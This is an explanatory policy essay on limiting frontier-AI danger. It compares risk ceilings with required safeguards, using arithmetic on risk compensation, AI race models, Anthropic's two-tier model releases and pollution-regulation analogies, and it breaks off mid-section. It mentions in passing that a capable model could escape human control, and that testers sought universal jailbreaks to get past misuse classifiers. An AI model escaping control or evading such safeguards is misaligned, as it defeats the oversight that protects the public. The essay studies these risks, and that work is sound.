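# Risk ceilings and required safeguards as ways to limit the danger from frontier AI

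## What separates a risk ceiling from a list of required safeguards?

Frontier AI means AI models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most capable models in existence. A model that was at the frontier two years ago usually no longer is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build such models. Much of the worry about frontier models concerns a few very large harms. Terrorists might use a model to make a biological weapon, criminals might use one to attack a power grid, and a capable enough model might escape human control and do damage on its own.

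Governments and companies can use two broad kinds of rules to limit the danger from frontier AI. They can set a risk ceiling, which is a maximum level of risk, and let the developer choose how to stay under it. Or they can require particular safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and accept the risk that remains. Many policies mix the two, and readers can easily mistake one for the other.

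### What each rule demands

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Risk specialists also distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains after them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most mature safety-critical industries use these two concepts to judge whether a system is acceptable.

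A risk ceiling, also called a risk threshold or risk tolerance, is a limit, set in advance, on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give the example of Britain's nuclear regulator, which treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A developer under a ceiling estimates the residual risk of its plan and, if the estimate exceeds the limit, adds protections and estimates again.

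Nobody can observe a chance of 1 in 10,000 directly, so a regulator enforcing a ceiling has to check which routes to disaster the developer considered, what evidence supports each probability, and how the developer combined the probabilities. Koessler and colleagues expect this to take a lot of effort and expertise in each case. They add that regulators may have to produce their own estimates, because a company that faces a ceiling has an incentive to produce a low number.

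A safeguard requirement obliges a developer to have a stated protection in place, whatever the total risk. The developer must prove that the protection exists and, under a stricter rule, that it performs to a stated standard. The regulator can inspect the protection directly. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a study of safety rules for high-hazard industries, lists clear instructions and easy monitoring as advantages of this type of rule. It lists as drawbacks that such rules are less directly tied to the harm that prompted them and leave a firm little room to switch when a better method appears.

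A rule can include a number and still not be a risk ceiling. For example, the AI company xAI, whose framework Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed, set itself a limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limit is a standard for how well a safeguard works. If people sent the model a million such questions, it could answer nearly 50,000 and stay within the limit, regardless of how many of those answers would help someone hurt people.

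### One model under two rules

Suppose a regulator is choosing between two rules. Rule A: a deployment may raise the yearly chance of an attack killing over 1,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000. Rule B: the developer must install misuse filters, vet the people who get access, and protect the model's weights. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without any filters.)

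Suppose a model is good at biology and, to use invented figures, releasing it publicly with no protections would raise the yearly chance of such an attack by 10 in 10,000. The developer installs all three safeguards that Rule B lists, which together remove 80% of the added risk and leave an increase of 2 in 10,000. The release passes Rule B but fails Rule A, because the remaining increase is twice what Rule A allows.

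The developer then drops the public release and puts the same model inside a product that sorts insurance claims. A customer uploads a form and gets back one of twelve codes. The product has no misuse filters or vetting because customers can't ask the model anything. The remaining danger is theft of the weights, which the developer guards well, and the estimated risk is 1 in 50,000. This deployment passes Rule A comfortably, but an inspector would have to reject it under Rule B.

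Rule A rejects the dangerous deployment and allows the harmless one, but the first verdict depends on a precise estimate of how well the safeguards work. Had they removed 90 percent of the added risk instead of 80 percent, the residual increase would have been 1 in 10,000, and the same release would have been legal. Rule A therefore requires someone to tell 80 percent from 90 percent for a kind of attack that has hardly ever happened, while Rule B requires no such measurement.

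Compliance with Rule A also depends on facts outside the developer's control. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared. If a new terrorist group with trained biologists appears, a deployment that met Rule A in January may break it in June even if the model hasn't changed, while its compliance with Rule B would not change.

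The wording of a ceiling also involves choices that are easy to miss. "Raise" implies a comparison with some baseline, such as a world without the model. The figure of 1,000 deaths leaves out an attack that kills 900, and it puts an attack that kills a million in the same class as one that kills 1,001. Regulators in other fields often avoid this by setting a series of limits, with a lower permitted likelihood for each larger death toll. Developing a biological weapon can take several years, as Koessler and colleagues note, so an assessor who takes "yearly" to mean only harm within twelve months of release would miss it.

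### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In AI policy the word "threshold" can refer to any of three quantities, and Koessler and colleagues give each its own job.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, never to decide whether a model is acceptable.

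A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. An example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers test for such abilities, and these tests are far from perfect but less uncertain than estimates of risk.

A risk threshold is a risk ceiling as defined above. Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds the ideal basis for deciding when a model needs more protection, but also immature, because risk estimates are unreliable. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and letting them inform decisions but not determine them. Other experts seem to hold a similar view. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that risk thresholds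 should inform deployment decisions averaged 1.22, while a strict rule against deploying any system over the threshold averaged exactly 0.

Capability thresholds, the most common kind in company policies, sit between Rule A and Rule B. They resemble a ceiling because each is supposed to mark the point where risk would become too high without adequate protections. A developer may go ahead if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and has those protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of company policies, therefore treats each capability threshold as an implicit risk tolerance. But thresholds also resemble Rule B, because crossing one brings a set of safeguards into force. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, called the thresholds "Capability Thresholds"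 and the safeguards "Required Safeguards".

A developer can work through this sequence without estimating a risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic's tests had not shown that Claude Opus 4 was over the relevant threshold, but the company released it under stricter protections in 2025 because it could not rule that out. The decision was cautious and sensible on the evidence, but it did not establish how much danger remained.

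Some proposals try to close that gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a second test, applied once the safeguards are in place, of whether the protected model is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) goes further by linking a risk ceiling, a measured level of capability and a required strength of safeguard, so that any two determine the third. A developer who knows the ceiling and the model's capability can then work out how strong the safeguards must be. On this view, a well-made safeguard requirement is a risk ceiling translated into engineering terms. The translation requires a stated ceiling and is only as good as the model of risk behind it.

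### What a ceiling can cover

A ceiling may be a number or a phrase. "Only proceed if risk is deemed low" is a ceiling of a sort, though Koessler and colleagues find that regulators in other industries very rarely use verbal ones. One problem with a verbal ceiling is that whoever applies it also decides what it means. The policy with the implicit tolerances also promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, and the assessors judged those words vague and discretionary. A ceiling can also give the likelihood as a number and describe the harm in words. Campos and colleagues, for example, suggest a limit of a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

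A ceiling also needs a scope, which could be one model, one deployment, one company or the whole industry. The narrower the scope, the stricter the figure has to be to give the same protection. For example, the US regulator of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined, roughly their sum. Rule A applies to each deployment, so twenty deployments could each use their full allowance and together add a risk of about 1 in 500 per year.

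A rate ceiling limits risk per unit of activity, such as a flight-hour or a query to a model, while a total ceiling limits the sum over all activity. Aviation's target of one in a billion per flight-hour is a rate ceiling. If a similar rule for AI allowed each query a one-in-a-trillion chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the permitted risk at a billion queries a year would be about 1 in 1,000. A company that grew to ten billion queries a year would still comply with the rule, though the permitted risk would rise to about 1 in 100.

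A monthly or yearly risk limit covers all activity in that period, so extra queries count against it, but the risk it allows still adds up from one period to the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may incur at, for example, 1 percent per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would run a cumulative risk of about 11 percent.

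*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, which builds up with each gain in capability. A company that halves its pace of development halves the training danger per month, but the total danger of reaching a given capability stays the same unless the company uses the extra time to learn how to make later steps safer. A company could therefore meet a monthly cap just by slowing down, without reducing the total danger from training.

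### An older version of the same choice

Regulators faced this choice long before AI. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) distinguishes design standards, which specify how to comply, from performance standards, which specify the outcome and leave the method to the firm. Rule B is mostly a design standard and Rule A a performance standard. Performance standards let firms look for the cheapest method, and they work better when technology and hazards are new.

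How precisely a rule is written is a separate matter. A railway may have to keep plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard, or it may have to keep them at least three feet away. Both are performance standards, but only the second sets a distance that an inspector can measure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules for frontier AI are easier to enforce but become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and making the rules more specific as regulators learn.

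Coglianese and Nash distinguish standards that rest on measurement, such as monitoring a smokestack's emissions, from those that rest on prediction, such as simulating a nuclear plant on a computer. Rule A contains a precise number, as the three-foot rule does, but it is harder to apply because a ceiling on the risk of a rare catastrophe rests on prediction. A regulator can dictate how firms must model the risk, but that may bring back much of the rigidity that performance standards were meant to avoid.

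Performance standards have another weakness. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) warns that firms tend to read "do not exceed X" as permission to operate however they like up to X. A ceiling on AI risk would give a developer little reason to go below it. It would still constrain a developer who wanted to build something larger, whereas a list of safeguards, once satisfied, would not. The case for ceilings thus depends equally on whether they alone can prevent offsetting (the loss of a safety gain because people respond with more, larger or riskier activity) and on whether anyone can estimate the risk from AI well enough to enforce a ceiling.

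## How can required safeguards leave total risk unchanged?

A safeguard requirement controls only part of what determines total harm. The harm to expect from an AI model over a year is roughly a product:

expected harm = uses × hazard per use × share of hazard not blocked

Uses are the queries or tasks that people give the model. Hazard per use is the average harm each use would do without safeguards. The last term is whatever gets past the filters and other protections. A safeguard requirement usually limits only this last term.

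Suppose an unprotected model would do 100 units of harm a year. A safeguard that blocks 90 percent of the harm leaves 10 units. Because the model now seems safe, the developer opens it to more people, and a fivefold increase in use raises the harm to 50. If the developer also switches to a more capable model that is twice as harmful per use, the harm returns to 100. The safeguard still blocks 90 percent of the harm and would still pass an inspection.

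The offset fraction is the share of a safeguard's gain that people cancel by responding to it. In this example the safeguard would have saved 90 units if nobody had changed their behavior. Fivefold use gives back 40 of those 90 units, so the offset fraction is 44 percent. Once the hazard per use doubles as well, it is 100 percent. If b is the share of hazard blocked, and g is the factor by which the response multiplies uses times hazard per use, then

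offset fraction = (1 − b)(g − 1) / b

and the whole gain is gone when g reaches 1/(1 − b). That takes a doubling if the safeguard blocks 50 percent of the hazard, a tenfold increase if it blocks 90 percent, and a hundredfold increase if it blocks 99 percent. Weak safeguards are much easier to cancel out than strong ones.

Growth in use counts as offsetting only if the safeguard causes it. If use would have grown fivefold anyway, harm would have been 500 units without the safeguard instead of 50, so the safeguard has had its full effect. Someone who compared only the harm before and after would wrongly find an offset of 44 percent. A ceiling on total harm would apply in the same way whether or not the safeguard caused the growth.

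Developers can offset a safety gain in several ways. Wider release raises the number of uses, and more capable models raise the hazard per use. Looser access, such as narrower filters or lighter checks on customers, raises the share of hazard that gets through. If safeguards block 80 percent of the harm instead of 90 percent, twice as much gets through. Faster schedules bring the next model's hazards sooner and leave less time to find flaws in its protections.

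Safety work can also raise capability directly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. Scores on MT-Bench, which developers use to measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 79 percent correlation with capability. A developer who improves such a score may have made the model safer, more capable, or both.

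The formula is crude because it treats all uses as equally risky. Ten extra users who are biologists and want to commit a biological attack add much more to the risk of one than a million extra insurance clerks, who add almost nothing. A company's total number of queries is therefore a poor guide to how much of a safety gain has been offset by increased use.

### Evidence from drivers

Road safety researchers call offsetting "risk compensation", and energy economists call a similar effect "rebound". The best-known evidence concerns cars. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes, padded instrument panels and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman then studied trends in road deaths, allowing for economic and other factors. His most confident result was that the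 rules had not affected the highway death rate (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023).

Peltzman's explanation was that better-protected drivers took more risks, and the extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them. That would be an offset fraction of about 100 percent. His evidence on driving itself was weaker than his main result. The abstract of his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes it as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants.

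Later researchers had better data. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) studied all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Nearly all of them passed seat-belt laws in that period, but in different years and with different enforcement. Like some earlier researchers, they looked separately at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt doesn't protect these people, so more of them should die as belt use rises if belts make drivers careless.

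Comparing states with one another gives a misleading picture of what seat belts do, because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. When Cohen and Einav made this comparison, higher belt use went with more deaths among car occupants. When they compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use went with fewer deaths. They then isolated the changes in belt use that the new laws had caused, and the estimated benefit roughly doubled, to about 136 lives saved a year for each extra percentage point of belt use. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars, and they traced some earlier findings of risk compensation to the failure to correct for who chooses to wear a belt.

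Seat belts still saved fewer lives than the government had promised. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the official figure of 5,536. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduced their core result and added 22 years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths, according to the study's entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*.

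The seat-belt research mostly tests whether people drive more dangerously, though, not whether they drive more. Cohen and Einav's estimates for car occupants are for deaths per mile, so they would miss extra deaths from additional driving. In their data, US road deaths per mile fell substantially between 1983 and 1997, but total deaths stayed roughly constant because Americans drove more. Seat belts need not have caused the extra driving. Still, a regulator who watched only the rate would have seen steady progress while the total barely changed.

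### Races in which safety buys performance

Drivers also differ from AI developers in their incentives. A reckless driver may die in the crash and gains little by getting ahead of other cars, whereas an AI developer may win a market by moving first, and a disaster would mostly hurt outsiders. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of such races to study how they affect safety.

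Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Each company picks a point on a curve that trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company can have more safety at the same performance, more performance at the same safety, or some of each. Competition pushes companies to choose performance, which can erase the whole safety gain.

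The exception is a company so close to the limit of what it can build that extra performance is prohibitively expensive. It can't use the gain to increase performance, so the breakthrough makes its systems safer. A small safety advance may therefore do the most good among reckless companies, which are already at the limit, and the least among moderately careful ones, which still have room to speed up. The model can also produce an offset above 100 percent, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

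*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a related model of competitive pressure, in which two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each state has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is x − s, so more safety means lower performance. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states equally. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to its rival, where η measures how much the states dislike losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to both. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning.

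If two rivals are equally capable and know it, these payoffs imply that both choose

s = 2 / (mη), up to a maximum of 1

In one example, losing is as bad as a disaster (η = 1). If a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 60 percent chance of winning (m = 4), both rivals settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. If the same lead gives an 88 percent chance of winning (m = 20), they settle on 0.1. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assumes that the better performer always wins, which is equivalent to an infinite m. Under that assumption, equal rivals in this example would cut safety to zero.

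The equation also shows that the effect of a breakthrough on safety depends on whether it changes how much a developer gains by cutting corners. Suppose a discovery gives both rivals 0.1 more safety at any given performance. This is the same as raising x by 0.1 for each of them, and x does not appear in the equation. Safety therefore stays where it was and the rivals put the entire gain into performance, an offset of 100 percent. Now suppose the discovery instead halves the performance that developers give up for each unit of safety. Cutting corners then gains them only half as much of a lead, so the rivals choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum, and the offset is zero.

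*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how scale affects risk. It assumes that developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, and that safety gets harder as performance rises. θ measures how much harder, while α and β measure how well safety and performance, respectively, respond to extra computing power. When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

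For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose both developers quadruple the computing power they use for each purpose. Each starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. If θ is 2, the odds halve and the chance falls to 82 percent, even though each developer uses four times as much computing power for safety. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 93 percent. A rule requiring a fixed share of computing power for safety would therefore not guarantee stable risk in either case. Nobody has measured θ well for frontier AI.

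*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing forever when that risk is low, but not when it is high. If so, a safeguard that cut the shared risk from high to low might also remove the firms' reason to slow down.

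Experiments on people are at an early stage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a repeated race in which unsafe steps sped up their progress but added to their own risk. The paper reports that falling behind pushed them toward unsafe choices. That supports the idea that competition matters, but the finding is about players' positions in the race, not how they respond to a new safeguard. The race models show what would follow from certain assumptions and have not been fitted to real companies. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, a summary of the Emery-Xu model by its developers, warns against changing one's views too much because of any single model, including theirs.

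### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures can be worse than useless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

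1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. AI will probably be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

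If all four premises hold, we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues do not apply this argument to all safety measures. The second and third premises fail for surgery, for example, because sterilizing a scalpel does not make later scalpels more dangerous.

People who reject the first premise, whom the paper calls optimists, think safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure is not certain. Suppose a failure that kills 20,000 people is certain without a safeguard, and the safeguard delays the failure until AI is powerful enough to kill 100,000. If failure remains certain, the safeguard has made things worse. But if it also creates an 85 percent chance that no failure ever happens, expected deaths fall to 15,000. In this example, any chance above 80 percent justifies the safeguard.

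Cappelen and colleagues reply that the required percentage keeps rising as AI becomes more powerful. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can realistically be. Near-perfect safety also takes precision that destruction doesn't require. Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to danger, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be disastrous once the systems are powerful enough. These are reasons to doubt that failure can be put off forever, but they fall well short of showing that failure is certain.

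Others would reject the second premise by arguing that the damage can be limited, as a safety net limits the harm from a climber's fall. The paper replies that the same human bottlenecks limit these measures, and that some harms, such as deaths, are irreversible. But it concedes that some protections both prevent falls and soften them. For example, handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher and also give her something to grab as she fell, so they could be worth providing.

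Another reply is that minimizing the size of the first failure is the wrong goal. Cappelen and colleagues give an example. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack far larger, but you should obviously still do it. They answer that AI is less predictable, since an early, small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a large one. That may be true, but then the case against a safeguard depends on how much people would learn from the small disaster, which the four premises don't specify.

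The third premise restates the offsetting claim. Chalk is dangerous only because the climber uses it to go higher. If something else kept her at four feet, the chalk would do no harm. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that anyone who accepts their argument might favor banning certain research or restricting hardware, as well as redirecting some safety work.

### One model, two releases

In 2026, Anthropic used safeguards to widen access to its models. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. It said it hoped to offer the same level of ability to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it judged that they could and released Fable 5 to the public, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level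 model for general use* (2026) reports that the change took less than three months.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a less capable model. On November 9, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 lacks them and is available only to authorized organizations. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users".

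Other changes could also have offset the safeguards. Mythos 5.2 scored 76 percent on a test of hacking ability, up from 62 percent for Mythos 5.1, and the price of Fable fell by a fifth, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The company had also narrowed Fable 5's biology filters to block fewer harmless requests, and it expanded the programs that give vetted users access with fewer restrictions. Fable 5.1 had come out on September 1, and the public got three versions of Fable in about five months. Some of this would surely have happened without any safeguards, and a filter that lets through more harmless requests doesn't necessarily let through more dangerous ones.

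These releases show that a safeguard can be the condition for wider use, but how much of the safety gain that wider use offset depends on what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that expected harm was 2 units a year from the restricted preview and 10 from the protected public release, and would have been 100 from an unprotected one. The safeguards then cut expected harm by 90 percent relative to an unprotected release, but the protected release still carried five times as much as the preview. Anthropic's own account suggests that the alternative was the preview, since it had made public release conditional on the safeguards. But it might have relaxed that condition under pressure from competitors, who might also have released equally dangerous models.

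The published figures do not supply the rest of the formula either. Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that rate does not show what share of the hazard they stop. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work as if the safeguards were absent. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Estimating an offset would also require knowing how many malicious people gained access and how much the model helped those who got past the filters.

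### When is extra use worth the extra harm?

More use also brings more benefits. When harm returns to 100 units in the opening example, people are using a better model five times as much. They may therefore be getting more than five times the benefit for the original amount of harm, and a regulator who called the safeguard a failure would be ignoring that gain. In Anthropic's June announcement, for example, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 finished in a day a software migration that would have taken a team over two months.

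Cappelen and colleagues accept this reasoning for aviation. Maintenance checklists may have encouraged airlines to fly larger planes, whose crashes kill more people, but people broadly agree that the benefits of mass air travel considerably outweigh the harm from occasional crashes. They are more doubtful about AI, because a powerful system that can cure diseases might also create them, and nobody can confidently say which effect would be larger.

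Risk compensation also depends on who bears the risk. A driver who goes faster because of a seat belt gets the benefit and takes much of the risk. An AI developer and its customers get most of the benefit from wider release, but a biological attack could harm anyone. Modeling Cooperation lists such harms to outsiders, along with competition and a lack of regulation, among the conditions that make risk compensation more likely. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will keep expanding release after the total harm exceeds the total benefit, even if it is required to block 90 percent of the hazard.

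## What do pollution caps and technology standards show?

Governments have used both kinds of rules against air pollution for decades, and inspectors can measure the results. The arithmetic of the previous section has a close counterpart there:

emissions = emission rate × output

A technology standard requires polluters to use a device that lowers their emission rate, which for a power plant might be kilograms of sulfur dioxide per unit of electricity. An emission-rate standard limits the rate itself, and a cap limits total emissions.

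Suppose a rule cuts emissions per unit of output by 20 percent and output then rises by 10 percent. Total emissions fall to 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of their old level, a drop of 12 percent instead of 20. If the rule caused the growth, the offset fraction is 8/20, or 40 percent. A 25 percent rise in output would cancel the whole reduction. Under a cap, the industry could still produce more, but only by lowering its emissions per unit further.

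### How the form of a rule changes output

Helfand (1988), in *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control*, worked out how a profit-seeking firm responds to different rules. She published her better-known article on the subject, *Standards versus Standards* (1991), three years later. The firm in her model uses two inputs. One of them, such as high-sulfur coal, adds to pollution, and the other reduces it. Both help the firm make its product. Helfand made each rule just strict enough to reach the same level of pollution and ranked the rules by how much the firm would produce, from least to most:

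1. a limit on output
2. a limit on the dirty input
3. a cap on total emissions
4. a limit on emissions per unit of output or input
5. a required minimum of the cleaning input

The cap on emissions leaves the firm with the highest profit, because the firm can choose the cheapest way to comply. Requiring a cleaning input, the rule most like a safeguard requirement, leads to the most production. Output can even be higher than with no rule, because the cleaning input also contributes to production. If the cleaning input makes the dirty input much more useful, the firm buys more of the dirty input too, and pollution can then rise under Helfand's equations. Safety work that also makes an AI model more capable could have a similar effect.

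Another weakness of limits on a rate is that companies can meet them through dilution. Helfand mentions a worry at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that if it limited water pollution per unit of water used, a factory could comply by using more water without cleaning anything up. Similarly, an AI company required to keep harmful answers below a set share of all answers could comply by attracting more harmless questions.

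Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) studied a rate standard that California was then planning for vehicle fuel. The standard limits the average carbon per unit of energy in the fuel a company sells. A company that sells gasoline and ethanol can comply by selling less gasoline or more ethanol, and doing some of each costs the least. The standard therefore works like a tax on gasoline and a subsidy for ethanol. But ethanol also causes carbon emissions, so a large enough increase in ethanol can raise total emissions.

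For example, suppose a company sells 100 units of gasoline, each causing 1 unit of carbon, and 20 units of ethanol, each causing 0.75. Total carbon is 115. If it switches to selling 95 units of gasoline and 40 of ethanol, average carbon per unit of fuel falls by about 3 percent, but total carbon rises to 125.

Holland and colleagues proved that this can happen but found it unlikely with realistic figures for the US fuel market. In their main simulations, a 10 percent cut in carbon per unit of energy reduced total emissions by 20 to 25 percent. Emissions fell by more than the rate because the standard made fuel more expensive and people bought less of it. In the scenario where buyers and producers respond least to prices, fuel use fell by 17 percent, so total emissions fell by about 25 percent (0.9 × 0.83 ≈ 0.75). In the scenario where they respond most, a 1 percent cut in the rate made fuel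 a cent cheaper, and people used slightly more of it.

A rate standard can therefore reduce total emissions a great deal if it is costly enough to discourage use, but this is an expensive way to do it. Holland and colleagues estimated the average cost of the 10 percent standard at $307 to $2,272 per metric ton of carbon dioxide, compared with $60 to $868 for the same reduction under a system equivalent to a cap with trading.

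### How large is energy rebound?

Economists have measured offsetting most thoroughly in energy use, where the offset fraction for energy savings is called rebound. Direct rebound occurs when people use the improved product more, such as by driving a fuel-efficient car more. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, put direct rebound at 5 to 40 percent in developed countries, with most studies between 5 and 25 percent. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an OECD analysis of 76 studies, found averages of 12 percent in the short run and 32 percent in the long run.

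People also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make or use. When Gillingham and colleagues included this spending, rebound was usually 20 to 40 percent. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) combined 43 studies of households and found a somewhat higher average of 41 to 52 percent.

Estimates for whole economies are higher still, because they include effects such as cheaper energy and faster growth. Brockway and colleagues (2021) found an average of 58 percent across 21 studies that simulated an economy and 71 percent across 12 that used other methods. Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021), in *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, estimated 78 to 101 percent after two years in five rich countries. These figures are much less certain than the household ones, since researchers can't rerun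 an economy without the efficiency gain. *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (DESNZ, 2026), a review for Britain's energy department, found estimates for industry from 1 percent to over 200 percent and attributed most of the variation to the researchers' methods.

Most estimates of the rebound are below 100 percent, so efficiency usually saves energy. Gillingham and colleagues expected the total rebound to stay below 60 percent in most cases. They found some small or negative savings where the efficient product was also better in other ways. In a Mexican program that helped households replace old appliances, new refrigerators cut electricity use by only 7 percent, and new air conditioners increased it. The new machines may have been larger or quieter, and so more attractive to use. Developers often release a new AI safeguard together with a more capable model, so the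 Mexican program is a closer comparison than a car with only its fuel economy changed.

None of these percentages can be applied to AI, however. Energy efficiency increases use because it lowers the user's bill. Holland and colleagues point out that motorists do not pay for carbon emissions, so cutting the carbon in fuel does not in itself make driving cheaper. AI users do not pay for the risk they impose on others either. A misuse filter increases use mainly when a company or regulator allows a wider release because of it, and energy studies do not measure that effect.

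### The sulfur dioxide cap

The best-known cap on total pollution began as a response to acid rain. Coal-burning power plants release sulfur dioxide, which damages lakes, forests and lungs. Helfand describes earlier US rules that limited new plants to 520 nanograms of sulfur dioxide per joule of fuel or required scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust. She attributes the scrubber rule largely to eastern politicians, who wanted to protect local mining jobs by stopping plants from switching to low-sulfur western coal. These rules did not limit the number of plants or how much they ran.

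The magazine *Regulation* (1990) described the president's plan to cut sulfur emissions by 10 million tons a year from their 1980 level. Congress adopted a cap that year. The program began in 1995 with the dirtiest plants, expanded to nearly all large fossil-fuel plants in 2000, and reached its final cap of 8.95 million tons a year in 2010.

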